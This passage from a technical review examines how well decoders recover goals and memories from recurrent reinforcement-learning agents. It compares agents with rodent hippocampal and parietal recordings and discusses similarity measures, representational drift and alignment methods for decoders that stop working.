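Kutscher and colleagues averaged the LSTM's activity from 15 to 8 seconds before each turn and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the turn would be left or right. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for left and right turns, was 82.1 per cent using the LSTM's activity, 79.1 per cent using the agent's raw body-sense input over the same seconds, and 74.7 per cent using the agent's walking and turning speeds. Most of the information needed to predict the turn was therefore already in the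 input, and the LSTM added only three points.

Even these three points may not reflect a decision about the coming turn. The test consisted of nine half-hour runs, and the agent used one skill throughout each. It turned mostly left with some skills and mostly right with others. The logarithm of the ratio of right to left turns had a standard deviation of 2.27 across runs, and a value of 2.27 means that about 91 per cent of turns go right. Kutscher and colleagues assigned individual turns to the training and test sets, so turns from the same run appeared in both. A decoder could score well by identifying the run, or the skill from its label in the LSTM's input, and predicting the usual direction.

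The fly recordings have the same weakness. Kutscher and colleagues pooled the turns of nine flies. One fly made 140 left turns and 2 right turns, and another made 27 left and 543 right. Based on their counts, predicting each turn only from which fly made it could reach a balanced accuracy of about 63 per cent. Decoding from brain activity scored 66.5 per cent. Because the two figures are close, the decoder may have relied partly on identifying the fly, if the recordings allow it to tell the flies apart.

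Kutscher and colleagues suggest that the LSTM encodes an ongoing strategy, which would make later turns predictable without the agent having planned each one. Their results fit that interpretation well, and the decoder may be detecting a lasting habit that the skill label supplied. Testing the decoder on turns that go against a run's usual direction could show whether the LSTM also encodes individual decisions.

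### Internal needs and hidden reward sites

ForageWorld's agents could observe how hungry they were. In the simpler survival game of *Inducing Functions through Reinforcement Learning without Task Specification* (Cho, Lee and Yoon, 2021), the agent observed its hunger and sickness only at the first step and had to keep track of them afterwards. At each step it met a predator, prey, rotten food or nothing, and could stay, run or eat. Hunger changed by fixed rules. For example, an agent that started with a hunger of 0.30 would reach 0.35 after staying, then 0.50 after running, and would return to 0 after eating prey.

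The recurrent part of this agent passed only two numbers from one step to the next. Over 200 episodes, these numbers correlated with the true hunger and sickness at 0.977 and 0.945, so Cho and colleagues did not need to fit a decoder. The agent earned nearly as much reward as one that always observed both variables, and about twice as much as one with no information about them. It also responded differently to the same object depending on how hungry and sick it was.

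The two numbers match the two needs partly because of the design. At the first step, the true values of hunger and sickness went directly to the part of the network that evaluates actions, through the same two channels that later carried the recurrent output. Training therefore strongly favored using the channels in the same way at later steps. An ordinary agent with hundreds of hidden units could store its needs in some other format. Knowing an agent's needs also does not reveal its current goal, since a very hungry agent may still run from a predator.

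Hawes and Nolan (2024), in *Reverse engineering recurrent network models reveals mechanisms for location memory*, trained agents to run along a track and reach a reward site that they could not observe before running on to the end. The agents received noisy signals about their own velocity. As an agent moved along the track, its network's activity moved around a ring. An agent trained with different reward sites in different contexts used the same ring in all of them, but each context changed the gain, which is how far a given velocity moved the activity around the ring. The activity therefore arrived at the same "reward zone" on the ring when the agent reached the reward site for that context.

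This mechanism could easily make a decoder's output misleading. Suppose the reward is at 100 cm in one context and at 150 cm in another. A position decoder fitted in the first context would output 100 cm when the agent reached 150 cm in the second, because the activity would be at the same point on the ring. The decoder would look inaccurate even though the agent's activity still indicated exactly when to stop. Decoding the ring activity might also reveal no separate record of the reward site, because the memory lies in how the network responds to velocity.

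Hawes and Nolan traced the mechanism to a structure in the input weights and used it to transplant a spatial memory from one context to another. They also found a small group of units, important for carrying velocity information, that traditional neuroscience methods had failed to identify. For an agent like this, studying how the hidden state changes may reveal more about the goal than decoding the state at any one moment.

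### The results side by side

In the third column, "neither" means that the variable was neither an input nor a training target.

| Study | Variable | Input or training target? | Decoder | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Position relative to the start, past and future | Current position was a training target | Ridge regression | Average displacement | Above chance for 50–100 steps either way; at chance without the position objective |
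| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Egocentric position | Neither | Ridge regression | Average displacement | At chance |
| Wijmans and colleagues | Collision on the last step | Neither, but easy to infer from recent inputs | Linear classifier | Random guessing, 50% | 98% |
| Wijmans and colleagues | Map of free space | Neither | Convolutional network | Untrained LSTM on the same paths, 12.5% overlap | 32.5% overlap |
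| Wijmans and colleagues | Location 100 steps earlier | Earlier positions were inputs | Small neural network | Hidden state from another episode, 3.2 m error | 1.0 m error |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Current subgoal (transformer) | Neither | Linear classifier | Guessing among four, 25% | About 50% |
| Kutscher and colleagues | Direction of a turn 8–15 s later | Neither, but a fixed skill label was an input | Logistic regression | Raw body-sense input, 79.1%; speeds, 74.7% | 82.1% |
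| Cho and colleagues | Hunger and sickness | Inputs at the first step only | None; two recurrent outputs compared directly | None | Correlations of 0.977 and 0.945 |
| Hawes and Nolan | Hidden reward site | Not in the input | Analysis of activity and weights | None | Same ring in every context, with a different gain |

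## Comparing agents with recordings from animals

Several groups have compared the activity of trained agents with recordings from animals doing a similar task, hoping that a close match would reveal how both solve it. In the most detailed comparison, Pedamonti and colleagues used the same method to analyse rats and agents on the plus maze with an allocentric and an egocentric rule.

### Rats and agents on the plus maze

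The agent's network is loosely modelled on the hippocampus. The agent's view of nine squares enters a layer of 50 GRUs that represents region CA3. This layer feeds a second layer that represents CA1. The second layer feeds an output that estimates the value of moving forward, rotating left or rotating right. A feedforward version replaces the GRUs with units that have no memory. Pedamonti and colleagues also trained both versions with a view of the whole maze.

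The animal data came from 612 CA1 neurons in five rats. The recordings covered the period from 2 s before the rat crossed a sensor near the reward to 4 s after, in bins of 0.2 s. For the agents, the researchers used the activity of the CA1 layer around the moment the agent reached the end of an arm, and counted each time step as 0.2 s. They then applied dPCA with three variables: strategy (the rule in force), time, and decision (whether the trial was correct, not whether the turn was left or right).

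| Component | Rats | Recurrent agent | Feedforward agent | Which agent was closer to the rats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Rules separate | Rules separate | Rules mixed | Recurrent |
| Time | Decays | Flat, then decays | Rises, then decays | Recurrent |
| Decision | Correct and incorrect trials differ before and after the reward | Differ only before the reward | Differ only before the reward | No significant difference (p = 0.834) |

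Strategy explained 27 per cent of the variance in the recurrent agent and 37 per cent in the rats. Components that mixed the variables explained 13 per cent in the recurrent agent, 17 per cent in the rats and 37 per cent in the feedforward agent. The feedforward agent's activity did not separate the rules, which is unsurprising because the agent never learned the allocentric task.

Recurrent agents that saw the whole maze matched the rats' neural recordings less well on strategy and time than agents with a small view did. Their strategy signal vanished right after the reward, while the rats' signal persisted. On the decision component, the two kinds of agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.887). The agents that saw the whole maze nevertheless matched the rats' movements slightly better.

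### What the components could contain

The strategy component may not reflect a memory of the rule. The analysis did not include the arm the rat entered as a variable, and in the task as simulated, all correct allocentric trials end in the east arm while half of the correct egocentric trials end in the west. A place cell that fires at 10 Hz in the east arm and is silent in the west would average 10 Hz on correct allocentric trials and 5 Hz on correct egocentric ones, although it responds only to location. The recordings cover the time the rats spent in the arms, so place cells could account for much of the 37 per cent unless the experimenters balanced the arms across rules.

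The decision component has the same problem, because a correct allocentric trial ends in one arm and an incorrect one in the other. Pedamonti and colleagues acknowledge that different paths could explain this component. Comparing the rules only on correct trials from the south would remove the confound for strategy.

The experimenters supplied the rule to the agents by switching output layers, so it is unclear how the hidden state could contain it. Agents with a single output layer failed unless they received a task signal as input, whereas the rats had to infer the rule by trial and error. If the cues near the start show only the agent's starting location, and its hidden state resets between trials, then an agent with fixed weights will have the same hidden state under both rules until its actions differ. A strategy component could then come from the different turns the agent makes under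 each rule, or from changes in the weights between blocks of trials if the agent was still learning during the recording.

Pedamonti and colleagues recorded the agents part-way through training so that their accuracy would be closer to that of the rats. This makes sense because a fully trained agent makes too few errors to analyse. But agents that match the rats at one stage of training may not match them at another, and even at this stage the agents made no errors on egocentric trials. dPCA therefore lacks one of the combinations it needs, which makes the agents' 27 and 13 per cent hard to compare with the rats' 37 and 17 per cent.

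The error measure also ignores the size of the curves and compares only their shapes. The researchers rescaled each component by its minimum and maximum, then averaged the squared differences between agent and rat. If a component falls from 10 to 0 in the rats and from 0.1 to 0 in the agent with the same shape, the error is zero. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, and flipping it turns a rescaled value u into 1 − u, so a perfect match can look poor unless the signs are aligned first.

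For the decision component, the error covered only the time before the reward. The agents and rats differed most clearly after the reward, when correct and incorrect trials converged in the agents but stayed apart in the rats. Pedamonti and colleagues attribute this difference to agents receiving their reward instantly while rats take several seconds to eat. That may be right, but the error does not test this explanation. The significance tests used 30 values per model, although the researchers describe only five training runs for each, so the very small p-values for strategy and time may overstate the evidence.

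A behavioural experiment is more informative. Removing the cues impaired rats on the allocentric task but not on the egocentric one, and Pedamonti and colleagues found the same pattern in the recurrent agents. The egocentric task only requires always turning right, so almost any system that had learned it would perform well without the cues. The allocentric result shows that both rats and agents depended on the cues, but not that they remembered them in the same way.

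### Place fields and sweeps from learning to predict

In *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, Jude and Hennig (2020) compared an agent with published findings on rats. Their agent, an LSTM with 380 units, moved through a T-maze whose arms led back to the start. It saw the colours of the surrounding walls and, halfway up the stem, heard a tone that indicated the rewarded side. They first trained it to predict the next wall colours, then added Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward for each action.

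They then stopped the trained agent at the junction and kept showing it the same view. The location decoded from the LSTM's activity moved down the cued arm, jumped to the other arm and later returned to the cued one. Johnson and Redish had reported similar sweeps in 2007 in rats that paused at a junction.

The agent normally turned without pausing, so it had no time for a sweep before it chose, even though the sweeps look like deliberation. Agents trained by Q-learning alone showed no sweeps but also learned the task perfectly, though they needed more than twice as many runs through the maze. The sweeps therefore depended on the prediction objective and were not necessary for choosing correctly.

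Two other resemblances have simpler explanations. As in rats, more units distinguished the cue phase from the choice phase than distinguished left turns from right turns. Jude and Hennig measured the first kind of selectivity as

(r_cue − r_choice) / (r_cue + r_choice),

where r_cue and r_choice are a unit's average activity at the cue point and at the junction. These are different places, so a unit with a place field at the cue point and no activity at the junction scores 1 even if it does not encode the phase of the task. The index for turns compares activity along the same stretch of corridor, so place fields do not inflate it in this way.

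The second resemblance concerns goals. Of the 163 units with a place field at the start of the maze, 59.5 per cent were active there only for rewards on one arm. Jude and Hennig interpret this as coding of the destination, but these units more likely reflected the arm the agent had just returned from. The tone was random and came later, so an agent setting out could not have known its destination.

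*Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* (2023) also links hippocampus-like activity to prediction, mostly in agents without recurrence. One module of the agent estimates the value of each action, and another learns to predict the agent's next internal state. The prediction module developed place fields, which shifted backwards with learning on a circular track, as they do in rodents. In a T-maze, its activity near the end of the stem came to differ between left-turn and right-turn trials.

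Without the prediction objective, place fields were much rarer and the difference near the end of the stem did not increase. In the T-maze comparison, however, the control agent's prediction module had random weights. The result therefore shows that training the module mattered, but another training target might have had the same effect. The agent chose its actions using the value module and never used its predictions to simulate a route, so activity resembling that of the hippocampus need not be part of planning.

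### Replay with and without planning

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built an agent that plans. It has 100 GRUs and must find a hidden goal in a small maze, then return to it repeatedly from random places. It can perform a rollout instead of moving, in which it imagines up to eight actions and predicts where each would lead. At the next step, it receives as input the imagined actions and a signal for whether they reached the predicted goal. Each episode lasts 20 seconds, of which a rollout takes 120 ms and a move takes 400 ms.

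Jensen and colleagues compared these rollouts with hippocampal replays, brief sequences of place-cell activity that trace a path while a rat stands still. They reanalysed 37 recording sessions with 187 to 333 neurons each. Replays avoided walls and passed through the goal more often than expected by chance. The rat's next move was also more likely to match a replay's first step if the replay had reached the goal. The same was true of the agent's rollouts.

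The researchers could test whether rollouts influenced the agent's behaviour. The more rollouts they forced it to perform, the fewer moves it needed to reach the goal, and this benefit was much weaker when they blocked the rollouts' feedback to the network. The agent became more likely to take a rollout's first action if the rollout reached the goal, and less likely if it missed. The researchers could not run these tests on the rats. A rat that already intends to take a good route might replay it and then follow it, even if the replay has no effect on its choice.

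Some of the resemblance comes from the design. Jensen and colleagues designed rollouts to be spatial paths that occur only while the agent is stationary, as replays do. They also trained the network to predict the goal's location, so decoding the goal from its hidden state would not show that reward alone had led the agent to store it. But the agent learned when to use rollouts. It performed more of them far from the goal and early in a trial, when people doing the same task also spent longer thinking.

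A network can also revisit places at rest without planning. Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks*, trained noisy networks only to track position or heading, with no reward or goal. According to their theory, the best update is approximately

Δr = [σ² ∇ log p(r) + D⁺ (df/ds)(ds/dt)] Δt + σ η.

Here r is the network's activity, p(r) is how often each activity pattern occurs during normal behaviour, and σ is the strength of the noise η. The first term in the brackets corrects for noise by pushing the activity towards patterns that occur more often. The second term updates the position estimate as the animal moves. In this term, s is the animal's position, f(s) is the output the network should produce, and D⁺ converts changes in that output into changes in activity.

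When the animal stops, the movement term disappears but the correction and the noise remain. If the variance of the noise then doubles, each activity pattern occurs about as often as it did during behaviour. In the trained networks, the decoded position wandered through the arena when the networks received no input.

This mechanism could explain part of the rat data. The rats returned to the same home location on every other trial, so activity that simply revisited common states would often pass through it. Jensen and colleagues also found that when a rat produced at least three replays before setting off for home, the third was more likely to reach the goal than the first. The mechanism would not explain this by itself, so the finding is better evidence of planning. But rats may tend to stop after a successful replay, in which case the first two replays would have failed in most trials with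 three or more.

### Similarity measures disagree

Researchers can also compute a single similarity score for two whole populations instead of matching individual components or sequences, but the result depends on the measure. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared task-trained recurrent networks with recordings from two areas of monkey cortex. The choice of measure changed which networks were most similar to the recordings, and even whether most of them did better than two baselines.

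One popular measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). If each row of X and Y holds the centred activity of one population in one sample, then

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

The matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ contain the similarity of each population's activity for every pair of samples, and the formula measures how closely the two matrices match. Signals with high variance dominate the result. Suppose a rat's activity consists of two uncorrelated signals, with time accounting for 90 per cent of the variance and the rule for 10 per cent, and an agent has the same time signal but no rule signal. The agent's CKA with the rat is 0.9/√(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.99, although no decoder could recover the rule from the agent's activity.

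Another measure, angular Procrustes, rotates one population to fit the other as closely as possible and converts the remaining angle into a score between 0 and 1. In this example it gives about 0.80.

Cloos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with real recordings. They started with random noise and gradually adjusted it to score higher on a measure of similarity to the neural data. With CKA, the adjusted data could score close to 1 even though a decoder recovered the task variable less accurately from them than from the neurons. They also found that no single threshold marks a good score. In one dataset, the score at which decoding from the adjusted data became nearly as accurate as decoding from the neurons ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

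Measures give different results partly because they discard different information. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes that representational similarity analysis with rank correlations depends only on the order of the distances between conditions, not on their size. Its scores are also very coarse when there are few conditions. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) gives the gap between neighbouring possible scores as 12/(m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of distances. The plus maze has six distances, so two agents' scores are either equal or at least 0.057 apart.

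The same paper compared three measures on 27 representations, some from trained models and some from simple controls. The measures ranked the representations similarly overall, but they agreed much less once the controls were removed. A finding that a trained agent resembles a rat more than a control does is therefore more reliable than a ranking among trained agents.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that similarity can reveal more. It cites correlations of 0.64 to 0.73 between three measures across many models, and argues that minimal solutions to hard tasks should be strongly aligned. If so, similarity would be better evidence on harder tasks. But the plus maze is not very hard, since always turning right usually works. Ordinary training also doesn't guarantee a minimal solution; some T-maze agents stored several bits when they needed only one.

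### Similar codes from different mechanisms

Different mechanisms could produce the same code, even if every measure agreed. In *A Multi-Region Brain Model to Elucidate the Role of Hippocampus*, Xie, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which mice run down a virtual corridor and turn towards the side where they saw more towers. Many CA1 neurons in these mice respond to particular combinations of position and accumulated evidence, although the correct choice depends only on the evidence.

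Xie and colleagues compared agents with different connections between simulated grid cells, hippocampal cells and a recurrent network that chose the actions. The agent whose grid cells combined movement with evidence learned efficiently and best reproduced the mouse data. But the researchers designed the hippocampal circuit in advance and trained the recurrent network by reward. The joint code therefore came largely from the wiring, so the match does not show that an ordinary recurrent agent would learn such a code from reward.

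The order in which a code develops can help distinguish mechanisms that produce the same final code. *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* (Sun, Winnubst and colleagues, 2025) followed thousands of CA1 neurons in each of 11 mice over days or weeks as they learned two virtual tracks that looked the same except for a cue indicating whether the reward would be near or far. At first, CA1 activity was similar in places that looked alike. With training, it became nearly uncorrelated between the two tracks, generally separating first just before the far reward site and later just before the near one.

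Several models, including certain recurrent networks, reached the same final code as the mice, but only one, a clone-structured causal graph, also went through the same stages. This model infers its hidden state from the sequence of observations, so it can represent two identical-looking places as different states. LSTMs did not naturally develop the mice's code. A comparison at a single stage of training, such as the one on the plus maze, cannot distinguish models that reach the same code through different stages.

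## Representational drift and decoders that stop working

Sun, Winnubst and colleagues recorded a hippocampal code while it was forming. Neural codes can also keep changing after an animal has mastered its task, which neuroscientists call representational drift. A decoder fitted one week may therefore fail a few weeks later, even though the animal behaves as before. The code in an agent's hidden state can drift too if training continues. Decoders also fail for other reasons, sometimes because the agent has begun to pursue a different goal.

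### Drift in the mouse brain

In the hippocampus, a partly different set of cells represents the same familiar place each day. One imaging experiment tracked 515 to 1,040 CA1 neurons in each of four mice, which ran back and forth along the same 84 cm track in ten sessions over 45 days. About 31 per cent of the tracked cells were active in any one session, but only 2.8 per cent were active in all ten. If a cell had a place field in one session, the chance that it had one again was about 25 per cent after five days and 15 per cent after 30 days. When a cell had a field in both sessions, the field was usually in the same place.

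These recurring cells were enough to locate the mouse. Bayesian decoders had median errors of about 7 to 13 cm, even when fitted to data from 30 days earlier. However, the decoders fitted to earlier data used only cells with place fields on both days, which the researchers could identify only by analysing the later data. A decoder that still relied on cells that had since dropped out would probably have done worse.

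Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, found similar changes in an area that helps animals act on what they see. They followed five mice for about a month in a virtual T-maze. White or black walls at the start indicated which way to turn, and the walls then looked the same on every trial until the junction. The mice had already learned the task and performed well throughout. On a given day, about 29 per cent of active neurons distinguished the two kinds of trial, but only about 2 per cent of those did so on every day the researchers could identify them. In other mice, silencing the area reduced accuracy from about 85 per cent to just above chance, even weeks after they had learned the task, so the drifting code was probably still in use.

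A linear decoder fitted on one day became less accurate as the time between fitting and testing grew, but it stayed above chance. Driscoll and colleagues attribute this to many neurons losing or gaining a preference for one kind of trial, while only about 5 per cent switched from one kind to the other. When a neuron loses its preference, the decoder has less evidence to use, but a switch pushes its output towards the wrong answer. Decoders refitted each day stayed about equally accurate all month, so the population still carried the information.

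The stable part of the code may have reflected movement more than memory. In the cells whose relationship to behaviour was most consistent, fixed decoders did poorly along most of the maze. They worked well, and kept working for days, only in the last segment, where the mice turned. Driscoll and colleagues decoded only correct trials, so white walls always went with a left turn and black walls with a right turn. A decoder that keeps working for weeks in such a task might be detecting the turn, even if the code for the remembered cue has changed.

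### What counts as drift

*Learning continually with representational drift* (Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines drift as a change in how a network represents a task without a change in its performance on that task. If performance improves or declines, the change is learning or forgetting. Drift must also accumulate, so activity that varies around a constant average, for example because the animal's attention fluctuates, is noise.

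The definition of drift strictly requires the same inputs and behaviour at both times, but animals never repeat themselves exactly. To account for this, Driscoll and colleagues modelled each neuron's activity from the mouse's running, its position, the trial type and the reward. A model fitted on one day predicted the neuron's activity well on neighbouring days but no better than a null model after a few weeks. Differences in how the mice ran therefore explain little of the change.

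Other data are harder to classify. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift*, imaged CA1 for up to 56 days while mice learned several mazes with goals. Place fields formed, disappeared and persisted as the mice got better at navigating, so some of these changes count as learning. Mice can also have several CA1 maps of a single track, each stable over weeks. A researcher who compares only two sessions could mistake a switch between these maps for gradual change.

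According to van der Veldt and colleagues, drift is fastest in the hippocampus and slower in areas close to sensation or movement, and repeated experience of a task speeds it up. However, hippocampal codes are very stable in bats that fly fixed routes. A researcher comparing an agent's drift with that of a hippocampus would therefore have to specify the species and the task.

### Why a decoder can fail in an agent

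A decoder that once worked on an agent can fail in three situations, but only one of them, continued training, produces what neuroscientists call representational drift. Training changes the agent's weights, so the same observations can later lead to different hidden states. If this happens while the agent's behavior stays the same, its representation has drifted.

Even with frozen weights, the code can vary within an episode. The agent may store its goal along one direction of the hidden-state space just after seeing the cue and along another when it reaches the junction. Similarly, different neurons in parietal cortex are active at successive points of each trial, so Driscoll and colleagues fitted separate decoders for different parts of the maze. To find such changes in an agent, researchers can fit a decoder at each time step and test it at all the others. Because hidden units are noiseless,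 these changes will repeat in every episode with the same starting state and inputs.

An unusual event can also move the hidden state away from its usual values. If a person takes over the controls for a while, the agent receives observations that its own actions would not have produced. Its hidden state may then reach values that were absent from the data used to fit the decoder. The agent's weights have not changed, and the effect may fade once the agent is back in control.

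### How a rotated code defeats a decoder

A small example shows how badly an old decoder can do when the hidden state has lost nothing. Suppose two directions of the hidden state contain a goal signal g and an independent signal s, each with mean 0 and variance 1. At first the state is h = (g, s), and the decoder reads the goal from the first coordinate. Training then rotates the code by an angle θ:

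h′ = (g cos θ − s sin θ, g sin θ + s cos θ).

The old decoder still reads the first coordinate, so its error is g(1 − cos θ) + s sin θ. The mean squared error is (1 − cos θ)² + sin² θ = 2 − 2 cos θ. Since the goal has a variance of 1, the share of variance explained is

R² = 1 − (2 − 2 cos θ) = 2 cos θ − 1.

A refitted decoder computes h′₁ cos θ + h′₂ sin θ, which equals g exactly.

| Rotation | R², old decoder | R², refitted decoder | Accuracy of the old decoder for a north/south goal |
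|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 30° | 0.73 | 1 | 96% |
| 60° | 0 | 1 | 72% |
| 90° | −1 | 1 | 50% |

The last column assumes that g is +1 for north and −1 for south, that s is normally distributed, and that the decoder uses only the sign of its output. At 60° the old decoder explains none of the variance but still classifies the goal correctly in 72 per cent of cases. Its output has a correlation of 0.5 with the goal, but R² is zero because the output has the wrong scale and includes interference from s. Researchers who classify goals may therefore find much less drift than researchers who predict a continuous variable, even if the codes have changed by the same amount.

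The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the other signal, s. If s had a variance of 4, the old decoder's R² would be about zero at 30°. If s were absent, R² would be 0.75 even at 60°. An old decoder is therefore especially likely to fail when the goal code shares its directions with a strong signal, such as the agent's position.

The same arithmetic applies within an episode. If a network with frozen weights rotates its code by 3° at every step, a decoder fitted when the cue appears has an R² of zero 20 steps later. After 120 steps, the code returns to its original orientation.

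### Drift in trained networks

The agent's behaviour can survive a rotation of its code only if the part of the network that reads the hidden state changes to match. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this exactly in networks with two linear layers, where the hidden activity is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, the weights can change as follows:

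W₁ → QW₁ and W₂ → W₂Q⁻¹.

If a network's hidden activity h is multiplied by an invertible matrix Q and its readout weights by Q⁻¹, the output stays the same because Q⁻¹Q cancels, but the hidden activity becomes Qh. Braun and colleagues let a network's weights drift randomly among solutions that performed the task equally well. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden activity at the start soon became inaccurate, although the network's output had not changed.

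This analysis shows that drift can occur without any change in function, but it doesn't show how much drift ordinary training produces. Nonlinear networks have less freedom to rotate their codes, but they still have a good deal. Braun and colleagues took a network that classified handwritten digits and changed its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. In a recurrent network, swapping all the incoming and outgoing connections of two units of the same kind doesn't affect behaviour, but a decoder that relied on one of them will then receive the signal that the other used to carry.

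Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, measured how far a 256-unit recurrent network drifted as it learned 18 short tasks one after another. The tasks involved decisions, delays and matching. After each task, they saved the network and ran it on the same trials from the first task. Without protection, the network forgot most earlier tasks. They then mixed stored examples of earlier tasks into the training data. This method is called replay, but it is unrelated to replay in the hippocampus. With 300 stored trials per task, almost all task accuracies were at least 0.95 at every stage.

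The hidden states changed nonetheless. Si and Qin correlated the network's whole trajectory through a trial with the trajectories of later versions on the same trial. The correlation fell steadily, to 0.59 between the first version and the last. The units' average activity over a trial was more stable (a correlation of about 0.63) than the time courses of individual units (about 0.43). A decoder that depends on when particular units become active may therefore fail sooner than one that uses averages over the trial.

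A correlation of 0.59 does not determine how well an old decoder would work. In the two-dimensional example, the similarity between the old and new states is cos θ, so 0.59 would mean a rotation of about 54° and an R² of 0.18. But with 256 units, most of the change could lie in directions that don't affect the decoder's output. Si and Qin's network is also poorly suited to studying remembered rules, because its input identified the current task at every time step.

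How much a network drifts depends on how its designers prevent forgetting. Van der Veldt and colleagues point out that replay allows drift because it constrains what the network does but lets the weights change, while methods that penalise changes to important weights counteract drift. Networks can also drift without learning new tasks. When Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the updates of simple regression models in *Drift to Remember*, the weights kept changing while the training loss stayed steady.

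It is less clear whether learning something new speeds up drift in the code for something already learned. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite an analysis in which additional tasks sped up drift in artificial networks and an experiment in which new environments slowed it in mice. Driscoll and colleagues taught two of their mice new cues and found no significant change in the rate of drift across days.

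None of these artificial networks learned from reward. A reinforcement learning agent might drift differently because a small change in its behaviour changes the data it learns from next. Stable performance is also harder to verify in such an agent, because two different routes, or two different goals, can earn the same reward. Si and Qin were able to compare each of their networks' outputs with a correct answer.

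### A memory pushed off course

The drone-flying agent that Conrad and colleagues studied was trained by reinforcement learning, but its weights were fixed during the tests, so its memory did not drift. The researchers interrupted the agent by letting another controller steer the drone, usually for 10 or 20 steps. Meanwhile, the agent's LSTM kept receiving observations and proposing actions, which the drone did not carry out. They ran each flight twice from the same random seed, once with the interruption and once without.

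A decoder fitted to uninterrupted flights might do worse after an interruption because the memory has lost information or because it now stores the information differently. Three scores can separate these explanations. Let A be the decoder's score on uninterrupted flights, B its score after interruptions, and C the score of a new decoder fitted to the interrupted flights. Then

A − B = (A − C) + (C − B).

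The first bracket is the loss of information that a linear decoder can read, and the second is the drop caused by using a decoder made for a different code. If A were 0.80, B 0.50 and C 0.72, the total drop would be 0.30, with 0.08 from lost information and 0.22 from the mismatched decoder. In the rotation example, the first bracket is zero, so the entire drop comes from the mismatched decoder.

Conrad and colleagues estimated the loss both by comparing decoders fitted separately to each kind of flight, as in A − C, and by subtracting an estimate of the mismatch from A − B. The estimated losses were mostly positive from 15 to 60 steps after the agent regained control. They were largest for the agent's next action and for past conditions, and generally smaller for present conditions. Conrad and colleagues reason that the agent can use new observations to reconstruct the present but must rely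 on memory for the past.

The result for the next action shows that a lower score need not mean lost information. The agent's policy layers compute action probabilities from the hidden state, and their weights had not changed, so the hidden state must still have contained everything that determined those probabilities. The linear decoder probably did worse because the policy layers are nonlinear and the hidden state had moved into a region where a linear approximation fits them less well. Conrad and colleagues acknowledge that lower scores do not prove an irreversible loss and recommend trying nonlinear decoders next.

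The losses for past conditions could also occur even if the agent remembered as much as before. In an ordinary flight, the agent flies in habitual ways, so a decoder can partly infer where the drone was 30 steps ago from where it is now. For the first 15 steps of the test period, 30 steps ago falls during or just before the interruption, when the other controller's steering would have made this inference less reliable. Fitting a decoder to only the current observation, separately for each kind of flight, would show how much of the drop this explains.

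The disturbed memory seemed to impair flying. Conrad and colleagues counted how often an interrupted flight failed when its uninterrupted twin succeeded. This happened in 39 per cent of flights in the quarter with the smallest decoding losses and 54 per cent in the quarter with the largest. The association remained after they accounted for how far the interruption had moved and turned the drone and how close the nearest aircraft was.

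They also copied the memory from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted one, leaving the drone's position and current observation unchanged. Collisions increased by 4.6 per cent. A memory copied from a different uninterrupted flight would be a useful control, because any memory that does not fit the current situation might cause collisions.

Erasing the memory when the agent regained control made collisions more frequent, so the disturbed memory still contained something useful. The disturbance also tended to fade when Conrad and colleagues gave the interrupted and uninterrupted agents identical observations. The agents' hidden states converged, as one would expect from the stable loops that Li, Wu and colleagues found in trained agents. In real flights they converged much less, because the altered memory led to different actions, which led to different observations. Four five-step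 interruptions did less harm than one 20-step interruption. The interrupted flight failed and its uninterrupted twin succeeded in about 30 per cent of pairs with the four short interruptions, compared with 48 per cent with the long one.

### Refitting, aligning and comparing distances

The simplest remedy for a failing decoder is to fit a new one. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that a fixed decoder may distinguish two kinds of trial better than chance, but that a more accurate readout would have to change with the code. Refitting requires labelled episodes from every version of the agent and the same safeguards against overfitting as the original decoder. Researchers can also fit one decoder to several versions at once, which favours any directions in which the code has stayed the same.

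Alignment keeps the old decoder and transforms the new hidden states to fit it. Researchers run both versions of the agent on the same sequences of observations, reduce each set of hidden states to its main components and centre them, and put the results in matrices H_old and H_new with matching columns. They then look for the rotation or reflection Q that minimises

‖Q H_new − H_old‖², subject to QᵀQ = I.

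If the singular value decomposition of H_old H_newᵀ is USVᵀ, the solution is Q = UVᵀ. In the two-dimensional example, Q turns the code back by θ and the old decoder's R² returns to 1. Reducing to a few components matters because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, while one in 10 dimensions has 45.

Whether a few components are enough depends on how the network computes. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) propose in *Latent computing by biological neural networks* that populations of neurons compute with a small number of latent variables, each a weighted sum of the activity of many neurons. In their simulated recurrent networks, the dynamics of these variables could stay stable even after almost all the units had changed what they coded. The theory determines the latent variables only up to an invertible linear transformation, so matching them across versions may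 require stretching as well as rotation.

A sequence of observations recorded from the old version of an agent depends partly on that version's actions, and the new version might have acted differently. Feeding the new version the same sequence can therefore disrupt its memory, much as an interruption does. The problem is minor if both versions behave almost identically, but alignment becomes less reliable as their behaviour diverges.

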